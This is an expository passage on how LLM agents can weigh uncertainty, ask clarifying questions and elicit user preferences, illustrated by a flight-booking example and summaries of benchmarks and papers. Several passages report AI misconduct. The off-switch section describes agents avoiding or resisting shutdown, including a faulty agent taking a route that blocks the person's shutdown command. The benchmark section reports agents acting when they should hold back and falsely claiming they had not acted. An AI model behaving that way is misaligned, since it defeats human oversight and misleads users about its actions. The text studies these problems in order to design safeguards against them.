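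Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, argues that only stated confidence is practical for agents that run on a commercial model. Most providers do not expose the other signals, and sampling at every step is slow and expensive. Speed and expense matter less for a developer who has already graded the actions, since ten samples before a single payment take little time or money. However, sampling reveals only the model's uncertainty. If all ten samples take the conference date from the calendar, they will agree on the wrong date.

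A single confidence score also mixes two kinds of doubt. A low score may mean that the airline's website is hard to use, in which case the agent should proceed carefully, or that the request is unclear, in which case it should ask. Matsnev therefore has the agent separately score its confidence in the action and its uncertainty about the request at each step. The uncertainty score ranges from 0 for a fully specified goal to 1 for one that lacks critical details, and the agent must ask for clarification if it is 0.5 or higher.

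Matsnev tested this with five models on online shopping and simulated household tasks, after removing details from half the requests. The measure was F1, which combines the share of the agent's questions that were necessary with the share of incomplete requests that it asked about. A perfect score is 1. The table gives averages across the models, and its last row follows from half the requests being incomplete.

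| Method | Shopping | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One confidence score, kept in the agent's history | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate score for the request | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Asking about every request | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Separating the two kinds of doubt clearly helped, but the agents' F1 scores were still lower than those of an agent that always asks on shopping tasks, and about the same on household tasks. Constant asking scores well on F1 because the measure doesn't count correct decisions to stay silent when a request is complete. When those decisions are counted too, the five models were right on 62–76% of the household tasks, compared with 50% for an agent that always asks. The models also differed widely, and GPT-5.1 asked about 48% of the incomplete household requests but only about 10% of the incomplete shopping requests.

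Across Matsnev's five benchmarks, the average task success rate fell slightly, from 28.6% when the model reported one confidence score to 27.0% when it reported both. Matsnev attributes the drop to the model using some of its reasoning to judge whether the request was complete.

Overconfidence is a more serious problem for the break-even rule. GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its actual success rate on every benchmark, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points depending on the method and benchmark. If the Lisbon agent states a 2% chance of misreading when the true chance is 30%, the rule gives an expected loss of €4. That is less than the €5 cost of asking, so the agent buys the ticket without asking. A developer should therefore compare stated confidence with past outcomes and correct it before using it as *p*.

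### Sets of options with a known error rate

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that makes this kind of correction with a guarantee attached. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. Their system, KnowNo, handled requests such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl both stood on the counter. It works as follows:

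1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model chooses among the five as in a multiple-choice test, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score.
3. Before the robot goes into use, people label the right option in a few hundred example situations. The system records 1 minus the score that the model gave the right option in each.
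4. From these records, the system sets a cutoff that the right option clears in the required share of cases.
5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that clears the cutoff. If only one remains, it acts. Otherwise, it shows the remaining options to a person, who chooses.

With *N* labelled examples and a permitted error rate ε, the basic method sorts the recorded values from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. For 400 examples and an error rate of 15%, this is the 341st. If that value is 0.8, the cutoff is 0.2, so an agent that gave the night flight 55% and the daytime flight 35% would keep both and ask the user.

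The kept set is guaranteed to contain the right option in at least 85% of new situations, averaged over the sets of examples that people might have labeled. Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter cutoff so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence for the particular examples they had. If the person always chooses correctly from the kept set, the robot fails only when the right option is missing, so the same guarantee applies to completing the task.

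KnowNo does not need accurate scores from the model. With GPT-3.5, which favoured certain answer letters whatever the question, it still reached its target by asking for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with the better model. However, it can require many questions. A robot that sorted toy food according to a person's tastes succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help at least once in 92% of them.

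The guarantee holds only if all of its assumptions do. The new situations must resemble the labelled ones, so examples from short domestic trips are of little use for a conference abroad. The person must answer correctly, and the Lisbon user would get the date wrong. The text given to the model must contain everything relevant, including the unread email. The agent must also succeed in carrying out the action it chooses. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks.

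Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee counts every failure equally. An agent could meet the 85% target while making all its mistakes on non-refundable tickets, and a 15% error rate on those would cost an average of €30 per booking. A developer would do better to set a much lower error limit for costly actions and accept that the agent will ask more questions.

### Why an uncertain agent has reason to wait

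In the methods so far, the developer makes the agent check. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when an agent trying to benefit a person would choose to wait for that person's decision. The agent in the game can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. It does not know the action's value to the person, *U*. Switching off has a value of zero. If the agent waits, the person either allows the action or switches the agent off.

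Suppose there is a 70% chance that buying the ticket is worth €150 to the user and a 30% chance that it costs them €200. Buying at once is worth 0.7 × 150 − 0.3 × 200 = €45 on average. If the agent waits for the user to decide, and the user always decides correctly, the user blocks the bad purchases and the average rises to 0.7 × 150 = €105. Waiting therefore gains €60, which matches the value of asking under the break-even rule.

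Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general result for a person who decides correctly. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two choices, is

Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] · P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · P(*U* < 0) }

The first term is the average benefit the agent would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the average harm it would risk by acting at once. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than switching off or acting at once. If the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better. The game leaves out the cost of the interruption, so the developer still has to subtract the €5.

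The result weakens when the user makes mistakes. If the Lisbon user wrongly allows or blocks one purchase in ten, waiting is worth €88.50 and still beats buying at once. At an error rate above about 36%, it no longer does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. For a user whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, and an agent whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

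Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(*C*)

Here π′ is how steeply the user's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and P(*C*) is the chance that the user overrules the agent's best guess. Greater doubt on the agent's part raises the first term and makes waiting more attractive. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

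An agent that is wrongly certain it has understood the user has no reason to wait. Suppose the agent believes that the chance of a misreading is 1% when it is really 30%, and the user still errs one time in ten. The agent calculates that buying at once is worth €146.50 and waiting only about €133, so it buys. At the true 30%, waiting is worth €43.50 more to the user than buying. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the person is not fully rational, an agent with no uncertainty will not defer. Making the agent doubt everything would not solve this, because it would then do little useful work.

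Researchers disagree about whether an agent should ever overrule an error-prone person, with some seeing this behaviour as a feature and others as a bug (*AGI Safety Literature Review*, 2018). Overruling the person helps only if the agent's own model is right. In an example from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), the agent has a 10% chance of carrying a sign error in its reward function and does not account for that possibility. In half of the cases with the error, it takes an action that loses the person 50 points, whatever the person orders. This lowers the expected result by 2.5 points, while the most the person can gain is 2. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty agent has no incentive to obey it.

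When Carey hard-codes obedience to the command, the person's expected result is again positive, at 0.9 points. In a further version, though, the faulty agent takes a route that gives the person no chance to issue the command. For a flight booking, these results support putting the confirmation step in the payment system, outside the agent's own calculations, and giving the agent no other way to pay.

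The original game also assumes that the person knows what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops that assumption and finds that an agent may have reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational person, if each of them sees only part of the situation. For example, a user who hasn't read the organisers' email would approve a ticket for the old date, which an agent that has read it knows is worthless. The agent should show the user the email before asking for a decision.

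### Whether current agents hold back

These games describe agents that maximise expected value, but a language model may not behave that way. Liu and colleagues tested whether real agents hold back when they should, using 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should act in one version of each pair, but in the other a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or a contradiction in the records, means it should refuse or ask. An agent earns credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

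Across 17 models, the average score was 45.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 59.5% and 59.4%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, averaging 28%, and the Lisbon agent faces this problem once it has seen both the calendar entry and the organisers' email. Language models generated the tasks and GPT-5.4 helped to grade them, although three human reviewers each judged at least 94% of a sample to be well designed. Each model attempted each task only once, and newer models may do better.

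In the categories where the problem appeared only during the task, the agent had seen the problem in a tool's output before going ahead in 74% of the failures. In 2.6% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent took the action and then claimed it had not, which would mislead a user who read only its final message.

The models also held back correctly no more often in tasks that involved changing something (58.5%) than in tasks that asked only for information (61.8%). A developer therefore cannot rely on an agent to treat a non-refundable purchase differently from a fare search, and has to build that distinction into the tools.

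## Asking clarifying questions

Once a developer has made the agent stop before buying a non-refundable ticket, the agent can use the pause to ask the user what they want. It then needs a way to choose which questions to ask.

### Choosing between questions

A common approach is to prefer the question that should remove the most uncertainty. Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. If the agent gives its possible interpretations the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

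*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Four equally likely interpretations have an entropy of 2 bits, and a single certain one has an entropy of zero. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before it minus the average entropy that remains after the answer:

Gain = *H* − Σ P(*a*) · *H*(after answer *a*)

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats information gain as the ideal measure of a clarifying question, although no agent can compute it exactly over everything a user might want.

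The Lisbon booking allows a small exact case. Suppose the agent thinks the user might pay €0, €80, €120 or €160 extra to arrive rested, and considers the four amounts equally likely. It could ask either of these questions:

- "Would you pay more than €100 extra to arrive rested?" This splits the amounts two and two. Either answer leaves two equally likely amounts, or 1 bit, so the gain is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.
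- "Would you take a night flight to save €30?" Only a user who would pay nothing for rest says yes, so this splits the amounts one and three. A "yes" has a 25% chance and leaves no uncertainty. A "no" has a 75% chance and leaves three amounts, or 1.58 bits. The average remainder is 1.19 bits, so the gain is 0.81 bits.

By this measure the agent should ask about the €100. But suppose the night flight costs €90 and the daytime flight costs €120. Without asking, the agent would buy the daytime flight, because in three cases out of four the user values rest at more than the €30 difference. If the agent asks and learns that the user would pay more than €100, it still buys the daytime flight. If the user would not, the amount is either €0 or €80. At €0, the daytime flight would waste €30. At €80, the night flight would leave the user €50 worse off, even after the €30 saving. The daytime flight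 is therefore still the better choice on average. Since neither answer changes which ticket the agent buys, the question is worth nothing.

If the user answers yes to the question about the night flight, the agent switches flights and saves €30. That happens a quarter of the time, so asking saves €7.50 on average. This is more than the €5 cost of answering, so the break-even rule justifies the question.

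Before the agent has searched for fares, it can't tell which amounts matter, so information gain is a reasonable substitute for choosing questions. Once it has the fares, it should compare questions by how their answers could change which ticket it chooses.

### Questions that users can answer

These calculations assume the user knows the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied when that is likely, using reports of software bugs, where automatic tests show whether a repair worked. They used a language model to rewrite the reports, leaving out some kinds of information. An agent repaired 23.7% of the bugs across 700 rewritten reports, compared with 43.8% when it had the full reports.

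Shapley values indicate which omissions mattered most by measuring each kind of information's average contribution to success across different combinations. Descriptions of the error, such as the message the program printed when it crashed, contributed the most. Details of how to make the repair came next, and a description of the correct behaviour contributed less. This ranking is tentative because the margins of error overlap. Software versions also contributed a good deal, although only 3% of the vaguest original reports omitted them, so an agent that asks about whatever users most often omit may miss something more important.

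Vijayvargiya and colleagues then had two versions of GPT-5 write questions about the shortened reports. They counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions tended to be about something the user could see, copy or do. For example, a user can share an error message or look up a version number, but is unlikely to know the order in which a program's internal components run. As the number of questions grew, the share of answerable ones fell and the agent's success levelled off. In a later test, GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions per report, about 37% of which were answerable.

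A bug report is an imperfect record of what its author knows, so a real user might be able to answer some of the other 63%. The distinction is still useful for the Lisbon agent. The user can easily answer "Would landing at 6 a.m. be a problem?" but may not know which fare classes their employer's contract with the airline covers, so the agent should look that up.

### How much asking helps

Pu and colleagues at Scale AI built the LHAW benchmark to measure how agents handle long tasks when information is missing. It contains 285 incomplete variants of tasks from three existing collections, which cover work with online tools, office work and software repairs. They chose tasks on which agents did reasonably well when given the full request, so that failures would come from the missing information.

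A language model first marked the separate pieces of information in each request. It rated how badly the task would go without each piece and how easily an agent could guess it. The researchers then deleted one or two pieces, ran agents on the result several times and sorted the variants by what happened:

- In 121 outcome-critical variants, every attempt failed.
- In 94 divergent variants, at least one attempt succeeded, but the attempts ended differently.
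- In 70 benign variants, the agents reliably worked out what was missing and succeeded.

They discarded variants in which the deletion had created a different but complete task. For example, deleting the age range from "Find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves "find all users", which an agent can still carry out.

Sorting requests by outcome avoids having to guess which ones are too vague. A request that looks incomplete to a person may be benign if the agent can find the missing detail in a file, and asking about it would waste the user's time.

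The researchers then gave the agents a tool for asking questions. GPT-4.1 simulated the user, with the complete request in its instructions. The table shows the average success rate across models, counting a task as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Tasks | Full request | Information removed | Information removed, agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online tools | 96% | 44% | 73% |
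| Office work | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| Software repairs | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Asking clarifying questions helped in all three collections but on average did not make up for the missing information. The effect was largest where the information was essential. On the outcome-critical variants with online tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 14% of the time without questions and 70% with them. All these figures overstate success in practice because they allow three attempts, which a user buying a non-refundable ticket doesn't get.

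The five models in the study, all from late 2025, differed greatly in how readily they asked clarifying questions. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11%, and its success rate did not improve. With online tools, both models' success rates rose by 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions.

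The number of questions an agent asks also depends on what the developer tells it about the user. When Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions over 300 attempts, and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When they told it that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. With the original instructions, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points, so the 80 extra questions it asked when told the user was waiting added only 2.3 points.

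A vague detail can lead to more failures than a missing one. In a separate test with Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers compared deleting a detail with replacing it with a loose phrase such as "the file". The agent succeeded on 29.6% of tasks after deletion but only 19.2% after replacement. The researchers suggest that a loose phrase encourages the agent to make a confident wrong assumption, while an omission is easier to notice. A user who asks for "a sensible flight" may therefore get a worse result than one who doesn't mention timing.

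### Faults in the questions

Pu and colleagues used a language model as a judge to look for faults in the 920 attempts in which an agent asked something. The most common fault was the compound question, which combines several questions into one. For the Lisbon booking, an agent might ask, "Which airport do you prefer, do you need a checked bag, and are night flights all right?" The judge found badly formed questions, mostly compound ones, in 97% of GPT-5.2's attempts and 45% of Gemini 3 Flash's.

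Agents also asked too many questions, too few, or the wrong ones. The judge found that GPT-5.2 asked too many in 38% of its attempts, including questions about things the request already stated. It found that agents asked too few in 21% to 31% of attempts, depending on the model, and Gemini 3 Flash did so most often. In 35% to 47% of attempts, the agent asked about the wrong things, which often meant missing an essential detail.

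Asking too few questions was associated with failure. The judge found this fault in about a quarter of all attempts that included questions, but in nearly half of those that failed. This does not prove that more questions would have made the failed attempts succeed, since tasks with more missing information are harder anyway.

### Asking early and asking late

*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested newer models on 662 shopping tasks built from real Amazon products and reviews. An agent had to recommend one product within 100 tool calls. On average, each task had six requirements in the customer's request, two in a profile the agent could open, and two that it could learn only by asking. The agent passed if it found the intended product or another that met every requirement.

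Accuracy ranged from 19.5% for a small Qwen model to 57.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. All seven models did better on the requirements stated in the request than on the hidden ones. GPT-5.4, for example, met 88.1% of the requirements in the request, 69.8% of those in the profile and 70.9% of those it had to ask about. Nearly every model opened the profile, so the failures on profile requirements came mainly from not using the information in it.

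The models also differed in when and how often they asked questions. GPT-5.4 asked in every task, usually almost immediately, and averaged 3.8 questions to the customer. Opus 4.6 searched extensively first and averaged 0.3 questions, typically asking the first about halfway through. Opus 4.6 ran out of steps more often, so it finished only 84.6% of its tasks, compared with 99.4% for GPT-5.4. But Opus 4.6 was more accurate overall (57.1% versus 47.0%), and the models that asked early were no better at meeting the hidden requirements.

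The comparison is between different models that also search differently, so it does not show that asking late is better. Opus 4.6 asked hardly any questions, yet it met 68.6% of the requirements that only a question could reveal, almost as many as GPT-5.4. It must have met most of them without learning what they were, probably because the visible requirements were often enough to identify the right product. Meeting a requirement is therefore weak evidence that the agent knew about it.

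It makes sense for an agent booking a flight to search first and ask about preferences before paying. If it asks about night flights before it has seen any fares, it can't tell the user what a daytime flight would cost. After the search, it can ask whether arriving rested is worth paying €30 more for a daytime flight.

### Agents that assume or fail to notice

The agents in LHAW were told that the task might be missing critical information and that they should ask for it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested three research agents without this hint. These agents search the web and write long reports with citations. The researchers removed three kinds of detail from research questions: the scope, such as a period or place; technical terms; and preferences about the answer. They then sorted the agents' behaviour into three groups. The table shows the results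 for one set of questions, from which the researchers had removed all the details they could.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and went on | Did not notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

When the researchers removed only the scope, even GPT-5.4 asked clarifying questions in fewer than 2% of cases. In LHAW, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts with online tools. This difference suggests that the hint matters a great deal, although the models and tasks also differed. Developers should not expect an agent to ask unless instructed to.

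The resulting reports often missed what the user wanted to know. On the same set, GPT-5.4's average score for covering what the original question called for fell from 0.61 to 0.22. On two other sets, where the researchers checked the citations, its cited sources supported its claims about as often as before. In one case, the full question was about using an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery, and DR Tulu's report scored 0.83. When the mention of surgery was removed, the agent wrote mainly about bleeding from the lungs and scored 0.42. A user who checked only whether the sources supported the claims would not have noticed the change of subject.

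In three of the four types of incomplete question, reports in which the agent stated an assumption lost more quality than reports in which it had not noticed anything missing. Wen and colleagues suggest this may be because agents notice only the larger gaps, which are also harder to fill by guessing. A stated assumption still lets the reader of a report spot the problem and ask again, but if the Lisbon agent states its assumption after it has paid, the user has already lost the fare.

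### Training agents to ask

Developers can also train a model to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, developed a method called CIGAsk, which uses separate rewards for deciding when to ask and for asking well. They first fine-tuned a small Qwen model on example conversations that included clarifying questions, but the model still never asked any. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. It works as follows:

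1. The model attempts each request five times. In each attempt it can ask up to three questions before answering. GPT-4o plays the user and knows what the user meant.
2. The final answer earns a score for how closely its words match the correct answer.
3. A reward for *when* to ask depends on whether the dataset labels the request as ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous request. It loses 0.3 if it fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one. Not asking about a clear request earns nothing.
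4. A reward for *how* to ask measures the value of each reply. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with the user's reply included, and again with the reply removed.
5. Training then favours the attempts that scored best. The reward for how to ask goes to the individual question, while the other rewards count towards the whole attempt.

The reward in step 4 is 0.3 times the following gain, which the researchers keep within fixed limits:

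Gain = ln P(correct answer, with reply) − ln P(correct answer, without reply)

If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the gain is ln 3, or about 1.1, and the question scores 0.33. The question scores almost nothing if the user only repeats the request, because the probability barely changes.

One request was for the amount of a tax item from a table that listed both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user restated the request, and the model gave a wrong total. The trained model asked, "Which period are you asking about?" and then answered correctly.

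Li and colleagues also trained versions without one or both of the special rewards. The table gives the results on questions about financial tables, from one training run per version.

| Rewards used | Asked when request was ambiguous | Asked when request was clear | Answer score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 87% | 26% | 0.795 |
| How to ask only | 17% | 4% | 0.736 |
| When to ask only | 76% | 17% | 0.744 |
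| Neither | 9% | 4% | 0.683 |

The reward for when to ask had by far the larger effect on how often the model asked, while the reward for how to ask mainly improved the answers that followed. When the researchers had the model being trained score its own questions instead of using the frozen copy, it asked about only 23% of the ambiguous requests.

The best version still asked questions too often. About 16% of the requests in this dataset were ambiguous, so at these rates around six in ten of the requests it asked about were already clear. That may be acceptable when booking a flight, where an unnecessary question is a minor nuisance compared with a wasted fare, but probably not for an agent that handles dozens of small errands a day.

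The choice of reward affects whether a model learns to ask useful questions or merely informative ones. CIGAsk rewards a question when the reply makes the correct final answer more likely, so questions that don't affect the answer get little reward. Deng and colleagues instead reward a question when the reply makes a description of the user's whole goal more likely, which can favour questions about details that wouldn't change what the agent does. They trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of customer-service agents. In one comparison, it raised the success rate from 16.5% to 18.3% on shop tasks like those in its training, and from 14.3% to 17.3% on airline tasks, which it hadn't been trained on. When they instead rewarded questions that another language model judged to be good, success on the airline tasks fell to 8.0%. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the differences on them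 are uncertain.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues rewarded a model for asking about the information that had mattered most in their bug reports and for asking questions that users could answer. An agent given the model's questions fixed 36.8% of the bugs, about the same as with GPT-5's questions (35.6%), but the model asked 3.0 questions per report, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Without the reward for answerable questions, the agent fixed 24.4%, compared with 22.4% when no questions were asked, so asking about the right subject helped little if users couldn't answer.

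### Simulated users and real ones

Whenever agents received answers in these experiments, the answers came from a program, which replies more readily and consistently than people do. The simulated user in LHAW had the complete request, a list of the missing details and instructions to supply them exactly. In *EComAgentBench*, certain words in a question trigger a fixed reply, so any question containing "stars" or "rating" reveals the customer's minimum rating. A real user may misread the question, reply hours later, or answer only the last part of a compound question. They may also not know the answer, even to a question about their own wishes.

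Occasional wrong answers can make a question worthless. Suppose the Lisbon user gives the wrong answer to "Would you take a night flight to save €30?" one time in ten. After a "yes", there is still a 25% chance that the user wants to arrive rested, in which case the night flight leaves them €90 worse off on average, so the expected loss is €22.50. The expected saving from switching to the night flight is 75% of €30, which is also €22.50. The two cancel out, so the question is worth nothing, compared with €7.50 if the user were perfectly reliable.

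A simulated user can also be too helpful for training. Deng and colleagues point out that if it reveals the goal in reply to any question, the model can earn the reward with generic questions and never learns to ask good ones. Their simulated user therefore gives information only when asked specific, relevant questions. Li and colleagues trained with a cooperative simulated user and say they have not yet studied how well their method handles noisy or human replies.

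The bias can also work against the agent. A real user who is asked about seats may add that they hate night flights, but a scripted user never volunteers information. It can also fail to recognise a good question. Du and colleagues checked 651 well-aimed questions and found that 3.7% had failed to trigger the right reply because of their wording.

In a two-week study by Wen and colleagues, three junior researchers put their own questions to a research agent and rephrased them until they were satisfied with the answer. In 176 of the 203 pairs of first and final questions, the final version contained something the first lacked. The first version lacked the scope in 45% of these pairs, technical terms in 37% and preferences in 33%. Wen and colleagues also had a language model produce incomplete versions of the final questions. GPT-4o could tell these from the incomplete questions people had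 written only 54% to 58% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

This suggests that the incomplete requests in such experiments are realistic, at least for research questions. It is little evidence that the replies are realistic, because the three researchers were rewriting their own questions, not answering an agent's. The gains from asking are therefore best read as what an agent can achieve with a user who knows the missing details and supplies them. A developer can get a more realistic estimate by recording how often their own users skip a question, answer part of it or later change their answer, and making the simulated user do the same.

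### What asking a question proves

The Lisbon agent may ask whether a night flight would be all right but not notice that the calendar and the organisers' email give different dates. The question may reassure the user, who may then assume that the agent has thought of everything. In LHAW, agents that asked questions still often missed an essential detail.

The agent may also fail to use the answer. The judge in LHAW found that agents received correct information but did not use it properly in 7% to 15% of the attempts with questions. Among the failed attempts, the figure was 41% for Gemini 3 Flash and 35% for Gemini 3 Pro.

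A tester can check whether an agent acts on the answers to its questions by running the same booking twice, with the night flight €30 cheaper in both runs. In one run the simulated user accepts the night flight to save the money, and in the other they refuse. If the agent buys the same ticket both times, it did not act on the answer.

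## Eliciting preferences the user has not stated or not yet formed

A clarifying question works only if the user can answer it. The Lisbon user can say which airport they prefer, but may never have considered how much they would pay for a night's sleep. They may also have no opinion on fare conditions, because nobody has explained how these differ. In such cases the agent needs preference elicitation, a systematic way of finding out what the user wants.

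### Choosing a procedure

The main procedures differ in how much they ask of the user and in what the agent has to know beforehand.

| Procedure | In the Lisbon booking | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | "How much would you mind landing at 6 a.m., from 1 to 7?" | The agent has many options to sort quickly | A 5 has no fixed value in euros |
| Paired comparison | "A €150 daytime flight or a €100 night flight?" | The agent knows which few attributes conflict | One answer reveals little |
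| Trade-off question | "At what fare would a daytime flight be exactly as good as a €100 night flight?" | The agent needs a number | Many users have never worked it out |
| Reaction to an example | "This one changes planes in Madrid at 3 a.m. What do you think?" | The user knows what they dislike only when they see it | The answer depends on which examples the agent shows |
| Open interview | "What went wrong on your last work trip?" | The agent doesn't know which attributes matter | It takes time, and the agent may misread the answers |

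An agent can combine interviews and comparisons, for example by interviewing the user to find out that sleep matters and then using comparisons to find out how much. For one cheap ticket, probably only a single comparison is worth the user's time. An agent that will book someone's travel all year can justify a longer interview, because every later booking benefits from it.

### What one choice reveals

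The Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, turns paired choices into numbers. If option A is worth *u*ₐ to a person and option B is worth *u*ᵦ, the chance that the person picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*u*ₐ − *u*ᵦ))

This is noisy rationality applied to two options, so mistakes are more likely when the two are close in value.

Suppose the agent offers a daytime flight for €150 and a night flight for €100. Let *r* be what arriving rested is worth to the user in euros. The daytime flight is then better by *r* − 50. The model also needs a scale for how noisy the user's choices are. With a scale of €20, the chance of choosing the daytime flight is

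P(day) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r* − 50)/20)

Before asking, the agent considers four values of *r* equally likely. The user picks the daytime flight. The agent multiplies each value's probability by the chance that a user with that value would pick that flight, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Worth of arriving rested | Before the choice | Chance of choosing the daytime flight | After the choice |
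|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 25% | 7.6% | 3.4% |
| €40 | 25% | 37.8% | 16.8% |
| €80 | 25% | 81.8% | 36.5% |
| €120 | 25% | 97.1% | 43.3% |

The agent's average estimate rises from €60 to about €88. If the user had picked the night flight, it would have fallen to about €24. After this one choice, there is still a 20% chance that rest is worth less to the user than the €50 they just agreed to pay for it. With a noise scale of €50, that chance would be 33%. A developer can estimate the noise scale by asking users the same question twice and counting how often they change their answer.

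The calculation also assumes that the flights differ only in fare and rest. If the daytime flight is with the user's favourite airline, the agent will mistake the airline's appeal for a preference for rest.

### Choosing the next pair

A second comparison is most useful if the agent can't already predict the answer. After the first choice, the agent estimates a 94% probability that the user would prefer a €110 daytime flight to a €100 night flight, so it would learn almost nothing by asking. If the daytime flight costs €200, the probability is 42%, so it would learn much more.

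A useful question has an answer that is hard to predict and that depends on which of the remaining values of *r* is correct. The user's choice between two identical night flights would be a coin toss, but it would reveal nothing about how much they value sleep. At €200, a user who values rest at €40 would take the daytime flight about 5% of the time, and one who values it at €120 would take it about 73% of the time. Expected information gain, the measure used for clarifying questions, accounts for both requirements.

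As with clarifying questions, the agent should stop asking when further answers can't affect the purchase. If the €150 flight is still on sale, the user has already chosen it, and a second question only delays the booking. The agent does need to ask that question if the flight has sold out and the next daytime flight costs €200.

### Interviews by a language model

A paired comparison requires someone to decide beforehand which attributes to compare. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) left that decision to GPT-4. In the paper's method, generative active task elicitation, a language model interviews the user and chooses each question based on the previous answers.

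Each of the study's 388 participants was given one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. They then spent up to five minutes conveying their preferences by one method. GPT-4 asked some of them to judge cases it had invented, others yes-or-no questions, and others open questions. A comparison group wrote a paragraph describing their preferences, as someone writing a prompt would. For the articles only, two more groups labelled existing examples.

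Participants then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from the interview, paragraph or labels. The researchers measured how much more probability GPT-4 gave to each person's actual answers than it did with no information about that person.

The interviews beat the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons on final accuracy, and in 7 of 10 when the researchers also counted how quickly accuracy improved. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs on every subject, although the difference for the loaf of bread could have been due to chance. Participants found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less so. The study had only 20 to 30 people for each combination of subject and procedure and used a model that is now old, so the results are only early evidence that a short interview can reveal things a user would not have thought to write down.

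On the subject of email, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information at all. The researchers say this may be noise, but some participants had also described preferences they did not follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu".

GPT-4 chose its questions based only on a prompt to ask informative ones. Li and colleagues suggested adding an explicit measure of uncertainty, and *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) took a Bayesian approach. But better questions would not have helped the participant with the ".edu" address, who seems to have had no settled rule to report.

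### Preferences that form during the questioning

Psychologists have long found that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews an experiment about two programmes to reduce road casualties in Israel, where about 600 people died in traffic accidents each year. Programme X would cut annual deaths to 500 for $55 million, and Programme Y would cut them to 570 for $12 million. When researchers asked people to choose, 67% picked X.

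Other groups saw the same figures with one missing, and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Someone who wrote $30 million as the cost of X must have considered X too expensive at $55 million, so the researchers could infer that this person favoured the other programme. Only 4% of these inferred choices were for X.

According to the explanation Slovic reports, people asked to choose tend to go by the attribute they consider most important, here lives, because this is easy to do and justify. Filling in a number makes them weigh lives against money.

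Gambles produce a similar reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered 173 students pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. One pair was a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 33% chance of winning $16, each with a small loss otherwise. The students first chose one bet from each pair, then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. 127 of the 173 students priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one.

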